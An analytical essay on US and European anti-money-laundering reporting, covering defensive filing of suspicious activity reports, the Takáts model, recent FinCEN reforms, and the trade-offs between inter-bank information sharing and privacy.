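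People who repeat this figure often leave out that it is a median. American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering* reported that law enforcement followed up on only 4 percent of the SARs, and the Bank Policy Institute itself later applied the figure to all 640,000. But the overall share could be much higher or lower than the median if the largest banks differed from the rest. Banks also don't learn about every use of their SARs. A detective who finds a name in FinCEN's database and needs nothing more from the bank won't contact it, and a 2018 survey could not count uses in 2021.

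The survey has other evidence of low precision. The banks had classed about 2.36 million customers as "high risk", but at the median bank only about 6 percent of these customers were the subject of a SAR, and 0.3 percent were the subject of police inquiries. Sanctions screening, which compares customers and payments with lists of banned people and organisations, had a median true-match rate of 0.00004 percent, or four in ten million. When true matches are that rare, almost any error in matching names will produce far more false matches than true ones.

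The institute's members have a financial interest in these numbers, because looser rules would save them money. They employed over 14,000 people on Bank Secrecy Act compliance at a cost of about $2.4 billion. The study's stated purpose was to help address what it called an "outdated and misaligned" regime. The counts may still be accurate, but the study's main findings cover costs, filings and police inquiries, and leave out arrests and convictions, which would have been the strongest evidence in favor of the rules.

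### How a bigger fine can make reports less useful

Defensive filing means reporting to avoid a penalty for silence rather than because of real suspicion. The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built the first formal model of it. Takáts published a later version in *The Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2011. The 2006 model has one bank, one government and one transfer of money, and runs as follows:

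1. The transfer may or may not be laundering. Both sides know the odds but not the answer.
2. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer. If it does, it gets a private signal, either worrying or reassuring, which is right more often than not but never certain.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. It can't convey how strong its suspicion is.
4. The government sees only whether the bank reported, and decides how hard to investigate.
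5. If the government proves laundering and the bank did not report it, the bank pays a fine. It pays nothing for reporting an honest customer.

In an illustrative example that is not from Takáts, 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank's signal about each transfer is right 90 percent of the time. The signal flags 90 of the laundering transfers and 90 of the 900 legitimate ones. If the bank reports only those 180, half of its reports are right.

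If the government investigates 90 of the reported transfers and 10 of the unreported ones, it will catch about 45 launderers. (It has to investigate some unreported transfers, or the bank would have no reason to fear the fine.) But if the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, the government has no way to choose among them. If it investigates 100 at random, it will catch only about 10 launderers, the same as if the bank had reported nothing.

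The bank would report everything if the fine were high enough. It files on a transfer with a reassuring signal whenever:

chance it is laundering anyway × chance the government investigates × fine > cost of filing

There are 820 transfers with reassuring signals, and ten of them are laundering. The government also investigates ten of the 820. The chance that an unreported transfer leads to a fine is therefore 1/82 × 1/82, or about one in 6,700. If filing a report costs $100, the bank will not report these transfers as long as the fine is below about $672,000. Above that, reporting all of them is cheaper.

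A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $50 per transfer, the bank won't monitor unless the fine is at least about $62,000. The bank monitors and reports selectively only when the fine is between those two amounts. As the fine rises from zero, successful prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this an "information Laffer curve", after the curve in economics that shows tax revenue falling once rates are too high.

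He therefore first proposes lowering fines that are above the useful range. He also suggests a safe harbour, under which supervisors would promise not to fine banks for a certain period if they have good reporting records.

The less obvious remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report. Suppose software cuts the cost of filing from $100 to $5. Monitoring is then worthwhile for the bank only if the fine is at least about $46,000, but the bank starts reporting everything at about $34,000, so no fine produces selective reporting. A fee would restore the cost of filing and make the bank consider whether each report is worth sending. It would also charge the bank for the harm each weak report does by diluting the others. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to change behaviour, not raise revenue.

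Takáts also concludes that the fine should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. When laundering does more harm, the government investigates more, so a bank that fails to report it is more likely to be caught. The same fine then puts more pressure on the bank to report everything. By this argument, the USA PATRIOT Act, which increased fines after the attacks of September 2001, may have made reports less useful.

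Splitting a scheme makes each bank's signal less reliable. A model with one bank and one transfer can't represent the split directly, but it can represent the weaker signal. If the signal in the example is right only 60 percent of the time, a bank that reports every worrying transfer and no others sends 420 reports, of which 60 are right. If the government again divides 100 investigations according to the odds, it catches about 11 launderers, compared with ten if it investigated at random. The bank also starts reporting everything once the fine reaches about $21,000, which is less than the fine needed to make it monitor. So the remedies for defensive filing would do little against a well-split scheme, because even a bank that reported exactly what it suspected would give the government little information.

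### Evidence for crying wolf

Takáts compared the model with national trends. Fines and restitution for laundering increased sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's own fines for reporting failures grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. SARs from banks and similar institutions increased by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN worried that institutions were filing more reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

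The trends fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. Takáts had no comparison group of banks that faced lower fines, and much else changed in law enforcement after September 2001. Prosecutions began falling two years before the PATRIOT Act. He counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so he missed drug or fraud convictions that a SAR helped to obtain. He also had to assume that the amount of laundering, which nobody can measure precisely, stayed about the same. He describes the evidence as scattered and offers his policies as suggestions for debate.

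In a more careful test from Italy, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that inspectors had visited with changes at other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities took action afterwards. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, contrary to what the crying-wolf argument suggests.

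This doesn't refute Takáts, because in his model more pressure improves reporting until it becomes excessive, and the Italian banks may not yet have reached that point. But an increase in reports after a crackdown is not enough to show defensive filing. Someone also has to check the quality of the additional reports.

*Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to senators on behalf of large American banks, says that examiners neither know about nor consider how a bank has helped the police. Instead they look at what they can count, such as alerts and SARs. If so, a bank may file defensively even when a fine is unlikely, because a low count is awkward to explain at the next examination. The banks Baer represented wanted lighter rules, but his account fits GAO's complaint that banks seldom learn what became of their reports.

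The harm from defensive filing depends largely on how investigators use the reports. In Takáts's model, the government uses them to choose whom to investigate, and each additional weak report makes that choice harder. A detective who already has a suspect searches the database by name, so a million reports on other people don't hinder her. Defensive filing is therefore a strong argument against relying on suspicion reports to discover unknown schemes, but a much weaker one against keeping them as an archive.

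### Ronald Pol's 0.1 percent

Takáts wanted to keep suspicion reports and correct the incentives, but Ronald Pol thinks the whole policy has failed. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), he concludes that the policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and costs over a hundred times what it recovers.

*The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes figures showing that authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties. In *A criminal asked to design anti money laundering laws*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, Pol suggests that much of the system may be a waste of time and that some of it may do more harm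 than good.

These numbers are rough, and Pol acknowledges that the data are poorly validated. Still, the interception rate would be tiny on almost any estimate. The FBI put the amount laundered worldwide at between $600 billion and $1.5 trillion in 2001, and $3 billion is 0.2 to 0.5 percent of that.

Intercepted money may not be the right measure. Pol's earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths*, called it an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, reports that policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors around the EU gave a range of answers when asked what the policy was for. Police can convict drug traffickers without seizing much money, and if the aim is to deter launderers from using banks, success would leave no laundered money there to seize. Laundering networks flocked to TD Bank's unmonitored accounts, which suggests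 that monitoring elsewhere was at least a nuisance to them.

Pol fairly answers that a policy with many goals and few measurements can never be shown to fail. He complains that even the official ratings of countries' controls use simplistic metrics that cannot assess outcomes. But his figures cover everything from identity checks to the seizure of assets, so they can't isolate the effect of suspicion rules. Authorities might intercept little because most reports are false alarms, or because there are too few detectives to act on the correct ones. More precise reports would help if the problem is false alarms, but would do little if it is a shortage of detectives.

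### What regulators have changed

The US government accepts part of the criticism. In October 2025, FinCEN and four bank regulators issued FAQs on SARs in response to longtime industry requests, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the FAQs would reduce the burden on banks without making SARs less useful to law enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

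One of the answers shows how defensive habits develop. In October 2000, FinCEN offered a "general rule of thumb" that banks should report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people treated this as a requirement to separately review every customer who had been the subject of a SAR. FinCEN had to explain 25 years later that no such requirement existed.

FinCEN had long encouraged banks to document why they decided not to file a report, which added unnecessary work to not filing. Its answer that banks need not do this removed that extra work. In Takáts's terms, the change acts like a small fee on filing, because filing now takes more work relative to not filing. However, FinCEN's answers do not change the law, and a bank that fears a fine may go on filing as before.

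FinCEN issued the larger proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), on 7 April. The proposal separates the design of a bank's compliance programme from its day-to-day operation. A bank with a properly designed programme would face action from FinCEN or its regulator only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026). According to a guide in the National Law Review, FinCEN also acknowledges that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. Bank regulators would have to give FinCEN 30 days' written notice before taking significant action.

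This is close to Takáts's first remedy, because it would lower the expected penalty for an isolated missed report. But it includes no reporting fee and doesn't change the SAR and CTR requirements. The limits on enforcement would apply only to banks, so casinos and money transmitters would have as much reason to file defensively as they do now.

The Federal Reserve did not join the other bank regulators' companion proposal in April. It published its own on 7 July, which would also direct enforcement away from "isolated, technical, or immaterial" deficiencies, as Morrison Foerster reported. These rules were all still proposals on 30 November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after it became final, so any resulting change in the number or quality of SARs is unlikely to be visible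 before 2028.

### What fewer reports could miss

A bank can nearly always improve precision by flagging fewer people, but it will usually miss more launderers. In the earlier example of a bank with 1,000,000 accounts and launderers who do not split their money, a stricter rule might wrongly flag only 0.2 percent of honest customers but catch 40 percent of launderers instead of 80. Precision would rise from 3.9 percent to 16.7 percent. The bank would avoid nearly 18,000 false alerts but miss 400 launderers it used to flag.

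Whether this is a good trade depends on what a false alert costs. The banks in the 2018 survey spent about $150 per alert, calculated by dividing their whole Bank Secrecy Act budget by the number of alerts. This overstates the cost because the budget also paid for other work. At that price, the bank spends about $6,900 to flag each of the additional 400 launderers. That money could be well spent if investigators act on the reports, but it is wasted if nobody reads them, and the bank usually cannot know which will happen.

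Law enforcement veterans tend to resist cuts for this reason. Dennis Lormel (2018), a former FBI official, told a Senate subcommittee that bank reports were essential to defending national security and the economy, and that any reform should enhance rather than diminish them. His testimony doesn't establish how many reports are worth having. But a bank can't simply drop the useless ones, because it can't tell in advance which weak report will contain the account a detective needs years later.

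Cutting reports could especially hurt the detection of split schemes, because each bank has only weak grounds for suspicion. The agencies' 2025 answer on deposits near $10,000 spares many honest shopkeepers from being reported, but it also makes it easier for a bank not to report a launderer who makes two deposits of $9,000.

Raising the dollar thresholds, as the industry has proposed, would have a similar effect. GAO cites a FinCEN analysis that found banks would have filed 65 percent fewer CTRs and 21 percent fewer SARs if both thresholds had doubled in 2018. With the SAR threshold at $10,000 instead of $5,000, a launderer could have deposited $9,000 at each of ten banks and none would have had to report it, even if all ten had found it suspicious.

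## The case for sharing information between institutions

Advocates of information sharing start from the fact that even a bank with well-tuned monitoring rules and no fear of a fine would see only its own customers' business. According to *Beyond AML*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley on US anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, a single login or withdrawal may look suspicious only when compared with what other institutions saw.

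The evidence of a scam can be split between banks even when nobody sets out to evade a threshold. The mule account, which a scammer uses to move stolen money, is often at a different bank from the victims' accounts, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*. The victim's bank sees a payment that its customer authorised, while the mule's bank sees money arrive and leave. In Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026), a survey of 403 US institutions, 51 percent reported identifying mule activity only after losses.

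Pooling could also help with the base-rate problem. Suppose five banks have a million customers in total, and 1,000 of them are launderers who split their money. In the earlier example, a rule applied to one bank's records had a precision of 0.5 percent against such launderers. A rule applied to pooled records could flag anyone who deposits just under 10,000 dollars at three or more banks in a week. If it catches 80 percent of the launderers, and only one honest customer in 10,000 fits the pattern, then 800 of about 900 flags are correct, a precision of 89 percent.

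These rates are invented, and the result depends on how rare the pattern is among honest people. If one in 500 of them fits it, perhaps because some people who own several shops use a different bank for each, precision drops to 29 percent.

Sharing can also clear people of suspicion. If the florist had withdrawn her cash from a savings account at another bank, that bank could confirm it and the analyst could close the alert. FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020) lists this benefit, noting that more complete information sometimes shows that a transaction needs no SAR.

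Governments and banks have tried several designs. They differ mainly in how suspicious somebody has to be before any information moves.

| Design | Who sends what to whom | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Government query (US section 314(a)) | FinCEN sends names to thousands of institutions, which reply if they find a match | An investigator has credible evidence against a named suspect |
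| Bank to bank (US section 314(b)) | One institution sends facts or a question to another, which may answer | One institution suspects something |
| Shared platform (Singapore's COSMIC) | A bank sends a request, customer information or an alert to other member banks | The customer shows enough red flags to meet a threshold |
| Joint monitoring company (Transactie Monitoring Nederland) | Banks send coded payment records to a company, which sends alerts back | Nothing, because the company receives records of ordinary payments too |

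### The government asks every bank

Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, an agency gives a suspect's name to FinCEN, which normally sends institutions a list of names every two weeks. Each institution that receives the list must search within 14 days for accounts the suspects held in the past twelve months and transactions from the past six, but it replies only if it finds a match. The reply does not include the account records, so the investigator still needs a subpoena or similar legal process to get them.

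FinCEN reports that in fiscal 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects. All but 58 of the requests concerned money laundering. The 13,887 institutions covered by the programme returned 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. This is consistent with launderers spreading their money across institutions, but the figures include no comparison with ordinary people or companies, who may also use several.

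If every institution checked every name, they made about 96 million checks and found a match in roughly one of every 1,500. Software does most of the checking, and a check that finds no match creates no work for an investigator. The matches seem to be useful in at least some serious cases. Of the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's awards that year, 14 had used section 314(a).

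The drawback is that the search begins with a name, so it could find all five accounts of the man with 90,000 dollars only after a bank's report, an informant or some other lead had made him a suspect.

### One bank asks another

Section 314(b) of the same act lets institutions contact each other without going through the government. It is voluntary. An institution that shares information under it has a safe harbour from liability, including for not telling the customer, if it meets the conditions in FinCEN's regulations:

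1. It registers with FinCEN and names at least one contact person.
2. Before sharing, it takes reasonable steps to verify that the other institution has registered too, for example by checking FinCEN's list of participants.
3. It uses what it receives only to identify and report possible laundering or terrorist activity, to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction, or to comply with anti-money-laundering rules.
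4. It keeps the information secure and confidential.

The required level of suspicion is low. Under the 2020 fact sheet, an institution needed only a reasonable basis to believe that the information related to activity that might involve money laundering or terrorism. It did not have to identify criminal proceeds or decide conclusively that the activity was suspicious. It could share information about attempted transactions and attempts to recruit money mules.

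Section 314(b) does not relax the secrecy of SARs. An analyst may tell another bank that a man deposited 9,000 dollars on Tuesday and again on Thursday, and ask what he deposited there. But the two banks may discuss a SAR only if they are filing it together or considering doing so.

Section 314(b) could make the whole 90,000-dollar scheme much easier to uncover. In the earlier illustration, the chance that all five banks would independently report it was one in 100,000. With sharing, one suspicious bank is enough if it asks the other four and they all answer, so the chance of piecing together the whole scheme rises to 41 percent.

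That is the best case. In the other 59 percent of schemes, no bank becomes suspicious, so nobody asks. Even a suspicious bank may not know whom to ask, because more than 7,200 institutions are registered and a cash deposit, unlike a wire transfer, doesn't identify another bank.

Group sharing avoids some of these problems. Institutions can form an association to share information under the safe harbour, and a company that is not a financial institution can run it. Taylor, who works for the software company Nasdaq Verafin, writes in *FinCEN’s Updated 314(b) Guidance* (2026) that the company has offered a sharing network since 2015. But members must be financial institutions with anti-money-laundering duties, such as banks, casinos, insurers and money transmitters. In the invoice fraud, neither the manufacturer nor the AI providers would qualify on the basis of those businesses.

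### What FinCEN changed in 2025 and 2026

Banks have often hesitated to use section 314(b) for fraud, because the statute mentions money laundering and terrorist activity but not fraud. FinCEN addressed this in a fact sheet on 12 June 2026. The Treasury Department announced that institutions could share information about suspected fraud with any other eligible institution, and gave examples of warning signs, such as a customer who adds a new payee and then immediately sends it a large sum.

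FinCEN reasons that information about a suspected fraud may also be information about possible laundering, because laundering means dealing in the proceeds of certain listed crimes, and the list includes mail, wire and bank fraud. According to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026), a bank that suspects fraud can therefore share information without having to find the proceeds.

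The fact sheet also allows institutions to share information in real time and in any format, including over electronic platforms. They may exchange alerts from their monitoring software, device identification numbers, and decisions to open or close accounts. A bank may warn another registered bank about someone who isn't its customer, so that the second bank can recognise the person if they apply for an account. Speed matters most for scams, since a warning that arrives after the mule has emptied the account is too late to recover the money.

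Much of this was already in the 2020 fact sheet, which mentioned fraud among the underlying crimes, placed no limits on personal information, and allowed institutions to share by word of mouth or to send video footage and IP addresses (which identify a device's internet connection). According to *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing*, by the compliance software vendor Sphinx, the 2026 version removed a requirement that the information relate to one of the recipient's customers. The 2020 fact sheet contained no such requirement. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* describes the new guidance as significantly broadening the programme without changing any rule or law.

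Clearer guidance, with an explicit list of the data banks can share, can still change behaviour if uncertainty held them back. Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, told American Banker that banks had been unsure which kinds of data they could share, especially data from newer technologies.

FinCEN had addressed sharing abroad nine months earlier in *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (2025). The guidance applies the usual distinction between a SAR and the facts behind it when US banks share information with foreign banks. The Bank Secrecy Act generally does not stop a US bank from sending deposit records, the names of a company's owners, or alerts, but it does bar sending an analyst's conclusion that the activity was suspicious.

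The 2025 guidance, however, covers information that banks share outside the section 314(b) safe harbour, so its permission to share does not come with the safe harbour's protection from lawsuits. Under the 2026 fact sheet, the safe harbour covers sharing with a foreign institution only if that institution is registered and is itself subject to the US requirement to run an anti-money-laundering programme. A bank that sends a customer's records to an ordinary foreign bank therefore has to rely on other law if the customer sues. US privacy statutes and the foreign country's rules may also restrict what it can send.

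### Singapore's thresholds

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched COSMIC, a platform for banks to share information, on 1 April 2024. Parliament had passed a law in 2023 to allow the sharing. The first members were six large banks: DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered. COSMIC initially covers the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

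American banks can share on a reasonable suspicion and decide for themselves how much to send. COSMIC instead ties sharing to red flags and has three stages, with a higher threshold for the more serious ones:

1. **Request.** If a customer shows enough red flags, the bank may ask another member for information that would help it assess the risk.
2. **Provide.** If the customer's behaviour meets a higher threshold, the bank may send information to another member that has a link to the customer or the transactions, without waiting for a request.
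3. **Alert.** If the concerns are serious enough that the bank has filed a suspicion report and is ending the relationship, it may put the customer on a watchlist for the other members.

Sharing was voluntary at launch, but the regulator said it planned to make it compulsory in higher-risk cases and to bring in more institutions later.

Thresholds are meant to keep most honest customers' details off the platform, but they also make COSMIC less useful against a well-split scheme. Suppose a company receives large payments from unrelated businesses and sends them straight abroad. If it uses one bank, that bank might see several red flags and could then ask the others about the company. If it divides the payments among all six banks, each might see too little to justify even a request. COSMIC is better suited to schemes in which at least one bank handles a conspicuous part, or to customers who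 try another bank after one has dropped them.

### The Dutch monitoring company

Five Dutch banks tried sharing data without waiting for one of them to suspect a customer first. ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, de Volksbank and Triodos founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) in 2020 to monitor their payments together. The banks sent it transaction data on their business customers, with codes in place of names and account numbers. TMNL combined the data and looked for patterns across banks. When it found one, it sent an alert to the banks involved, whose analysts could identify the customers and investigate.

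The codes had to match across banks for this to work. If a company banks at both ABN AMRO and Rabobank, a shared code lets the software add up its payments without using its name. The software can also follow money that leaves one bank, passes through two companies' accounts at a second and ends at a third. No employee at any of those banks has to suspect anything beforehand.

This is the closest match to the advocates' argument, but it requires pooling the payments of a great many innocent companies. TMNL also covered only business data, so it would have missed a man who deposited drug money in his personal accounts. Extending joint monitoring to private customers required new legislation, and the government's bill to allow it met strong objections over privacy.

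In 2024, the European Union adopted a regulation that limits which customers banks may share information about. The banks concluded that TMNL's form of joint monitoring could not continue under the new rules and decided that year to wind the company down. Because they were responding to a change in the law, the closure is weak evidence about whether the method caught launderers.

### British and European sharing law

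The UK introduced its own protection in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since 15 January 2024, the Act has protected businesses from claims for breach of confidence and most other civil claims when they share customer information to prevent, detect or investigate economic crime. The protection doesn't override data protection law.

A British bank can share information under the Act in two main ways. It may answer another business that asks for information to help with its checks, or it may send a warning after taking action against a customer, such as closing an account or refusing a service, because of concerns about economic crime. The Act also allows certain businesses, including banks, to share information through a third party that runs a database. Because a warning comes only after a bank has been worried enough to act, it helps when an expelled customer moves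 to another bank, but does little when a customer uses five banks and none of them notices anything unusual.

Article 75 of EU Regulation 2024/1624, which applies from 10 July 2027, allows banks and other regulated businesses to form partnerships for sharing information. These partnerships may include public authorities. Supervisors must check a partnership's safeguards before it starts, in consultation with data protection authorities, and the members must assess its effects on privacy.

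Article 75 allows members of a partnership to share information only about customers who present a higher risk, or about whom they need more information to decide whether they do. There must therefore be a reason to single out a customer before the partnership can share their details. TMNL's design does not meet this condition, because it pooled the records of ordinary business customers to find out which ones deserved attention. European banks will be able to do something like what American banks do under section 314(b), with more supervision, but not what the Dutch banks attempted.

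### How much American banks share

The best public figures on the use of section 314(b) are FinCEN's counts of SARs that mention it. The table compares fiscal 2025 with the previous year, using FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions registered under section 314(b) | Over 6,100 | Over 7,200 |
| Institutions that cited it in a SAR | 1,693 | About 1,690 |
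| SARs that cited it | 48,223 | About 65,480 |
| All SARs | 4.7 million | 4.8 million |
| Share of SARs that cited it | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The number of SARs citing section 314(b) rose by 36 percent, while the number of institutions citing it barely changed. The growth therefore came from heavier use by a fairly small group, with the average per citing institution rising from 28 SARs to 39. About 1,100 more institutions were registered, but either the new ones mostly didn't cite 314(b) or they replaced others that had stopped citing it. Fiscal 2025 ended in September 2025, so these figures don't reflect the new fact sheet.

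The 1.4 percent probably understates how often banks share. FinCEN encourages institutions to mention section 314(b) in a SAR that benefited from it, but some may not. When another bank's answer clears a customer, the bank that asked may not file a SAR. But a mention doesn't prove that sharing helped, since an analyst might cite a request that nobody answered.

Some comparisons also understate participation. The 7,200 registered institutions equal about half the 13,887 in the section 314(a) programme, which is a rough comparison but a better one than Sphinx's. Sphinx compares roughly 6,100 participants with more than 324,000 filers of Bank Secrecy Act reports, which gives about 2 percent, but FinCEN's total includes electronic filers that are not financial institutions. Counting institutions also gives a small credit union the same weight as a national bank, even though ten filers accounted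 for about 45 percent of SARs in fiscal 2024.

Vendors of sharing software quote another figure. Taylor writes that "the Federal Reserve's 2026 Risk Officer Survey" shows 23 percent of institutions not enrolled in section 314(b) and fewer than one in five sharing regularly. This refers to the *2026 Risk Officer Report* from Federal Reserve Financial Services, which runs the central bank's payment services. It surveyed risk officers at institutions that use those services in the last quarter of 2025, with a margin of error of six percentage points. The report states that it is "not independent academic research".

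The 23 percent figure comes from a sample of the Federal Reserve's payment customers, not all businesses that could register, which may explain why it implies much higher enrolment than FinCEN's totals do. The claim about regular sharing fits the official numbers better, since fewer than a quarter of registered institutions cited section 314(b) in any SAR in fiscal 2025. Taylor's company sells a way to share more, but its main point, that many banks register and then do little, seems right.

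### Why banks share so little

One obstacle to sharing information between banks is the work involved. Taylor describes the usual method as an analyst emailing one other bank. The analyst has to find the right contact, explain the request without revealing a suspicious activity report, wait for a reply and record it. If she doesn't know where else the customer banks, she may have to do this several times, and she already has many alerts to review, most of which don't lead to a launderer. Electronic platforms reduce the work per request, but the bank has to pay for them and train its staff.

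Banks also fear lawsuits. The safe harbour covers fraud only because FinCEN interprets a statute on laundering and terrorism that way. Daniel Stipano, a lawyer at Davis Polk and a former official at a federal bank regulator, told American Banker that no court had tested the safe harbour, so it was unclear whether a judge would agree with FinCEN. A bank might win a lawsuit brought by a customer and still have to pay for its defence. A later administration could also rewrite FinCEN's guidance.

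The Bank Policy Institute told regulators that legal uncertainty discourages institutions from exchanging data that could stop scams before the money leaves the banking system. It wants Congress and the agencies to create safe harbours for sharing across industries. Large banks stand to gain from more legal protection, but their complaint is plausible because the bank that shares data takes the legal risk while others get much of the benefit.

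That mismatch would discourage sharing even if the law were clear. Suppose answering a request takes an hour of an analyst's time and saves the other bank $5,000. The two banks together are better off, but the one that answered has only lost an hour. Each bank would like the others to send warnings while it spends its time on its own customers, which economists call free-riding. A bank that has closed a launderer's account has also solved its own problem, so it gains little by telling the next bank about him.

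Asking another bank for information can also burden the bank that asks, because it must report what it has "reason to suspect" and the answer may give it that reason. For example, a bank that has seen two ordinary deposits of 9,000 dollars may learn about eight more, and it then has to investigate and probably file a SAR. A bank that cares mainly about avoiding work and penalties might prefer not to know. FinCEN's participation figures don't show whether banks stay out for this reason, because of the cost of sharing, or because they fear lawsuits. Clearer guidance would help most with the fear of lawsuits and would do very little to reduce free-riding.

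Supervisors could push banks to take part. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance Clarifying Fraud-Related Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* (2026) and a letter from the FDIC (2026) both promoted the new fact sheet on 9 July. The Federal Reserve's letter states that participation is voluntary, but lawyers at Sidley expect that examiners may start asking whether a bank's sharing policies are too narrow or too slow. McDermott's lawyers think it is not yet clear whether examiners will do so.

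Such pressure could overcome free-riding, but examiners who counted requests could also encourage defensive sharing, much as counting SARs may encourage defensive filing.

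## The case against sharing: privacy and wrongly flagged customers

Banks' reluctance to share information frustrates investigators, but it also keeps honest customers' records from spreading to other institutions. Opponents of sharing think some of that reluctance is worth preserving. They argue that pooling records puts everyone under surveillance to find a few launderers, that it lets one bank's mistake about a customer spread to every other bank, and that people who search for suspicious patterns can end up punishing customers just for fitting one.

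### Bank records and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so the police usually need a judge's warrant to go through someone's private papers. They can read a SAR without one because of two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s, which *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) contrasts with a later case.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), bankers challenged the Bank Secrecy Act and lost. De Mello Barreto identifies several features of the Act that helped persuade the Court. The government needed legal process, such as a subpoena, to access banks' records directly. The requirements covered particular kinds of transaction and did not amount to general surveillance, and the records were clearly connected to law enforcement. SARs, which took their present form in 1996, weaken the protection of legal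 process because a bank sends its account of a customer to the government without a subpoena.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey still had obtained a man's checks and deposit slips from his banks. The Supreme Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in information he had voluntarily given to a bank, a principle lawyers call the third-party doctrine. Congress restored some protection by statute in 1978 but still let banks file the reports that the Bank Secrecy Act requires.

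Critics take hope from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had collected months of a suspect's mobile phone location records from phone companies, and the Court required a warrant even though a third party held the data. According to de Mello Barreto, courts applying the decision ask how revealing the information is, how much of a person's life it covers, and whether people can avoid its collection. Bank records raise fairly strong privacy concerns on all three counts. A year of card payments can show which doctor a woman sees, which church she gives to and which party she supports, and she can hardly rent a flat without an account. Pooling reveals more by adding her activity at other banks.

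However, the majority in *Carpenter* said it was leaving *Miller* in place, so the argument is about what the law should be. And the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. Two banks that voluntarily share information under section 314(b) are probably not conducting a government search, though a court might see compulsory pooling differently.

Anthony thinks every search of FinCEN's data should require a warrant. An officer would then have to persuade someone outside the investigation before looking. But a warrant requires probable cause, and investigators often need financial records to establish it. Section 314(a) is a compromise, since it requires credible evidence against a named suspect but not a judge's approval. Dutch-style joint monitoring could not work under a warrant rule, because nobody knows whom to name until the software has checked everyone's payments.

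### Ten billion payments a year

Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law that limits privacy must be necessary and proportionate, whether the government or a private company handles the data. Legislators must therefore show that a measure works, that no less intrusive measure would be enough, and that the benefit justifies the intrusion.

In late 2022, the EU's member governments proposed letting banks share customer information with each other and with public authorities. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, wrote to legislators asking them to drop the idea. The EDPB (2023) said that sharing on this scale would result in "mass surveillance by private entities". It added that fighting crime is a public task and that limits on what banks pass to the authorities protect individuals. It also pointed out that no impact assessment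 had shown any benefit, because the governments added these provisions after the European Commission had assessed its original proposal.

The Dutch bill to extend joint monitoring to private customers drew more detailed criticism. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Nadere toelichting standpunten wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen* (2023), a letter from the Dutch data protection authority to the finance minister, describes how the five largest banks would have sent a central company data on all payments to and from businesses, and on all payments of 100 euros or more between private individuals. The five banks had about 90 percent of the market, and the data would have covered some 10 billion transactions a year by 35 million customers.

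Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, cites an estimate that banks made 68,000 reports of unusual transactions a year, of which the Dutch financial intelligence unit judged about 15,000 suspicious. That is roughly one suspicious transaction for every 670,000 payments. Earlier that year, in a submission to parliament, the authority had compared the plan for joint monitoring to frisking every payment. The ratio includes only transactions that banks had already noticed, though, and joint monitoring was meant to find those they had missed.

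The government had tried to meet the objections by replacing names with codes and setting the 100-euro floor. The authority accepted that codes greatly reduce the danger from a data leak, but said they do not reduce the risks of analysing people's payments. A customer whose payments look odd still attracts attention, and her own bank can identify her. A higher floor might have made the scheme proportionate, but would not have answered the authority's other objections. One of these was that laundering is international, while the scheme covered only Dutch banks. A launderer could get around it by moving one step of the laundering to a bank in Germany.

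The chairman of the Dutch banks' association, quoted by PrivacyWeb, replied that only joint monitoring can reveal laundering that looks ordinary at each bank. He is largely right about well-split schemes, as the example of the five banks showed. But it does not follow that joint monitoring would work, or that it needs everybody's payments. According to the campaign group Privacy First, the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, also found that nobody had demonstrated the need for joint monitoring.

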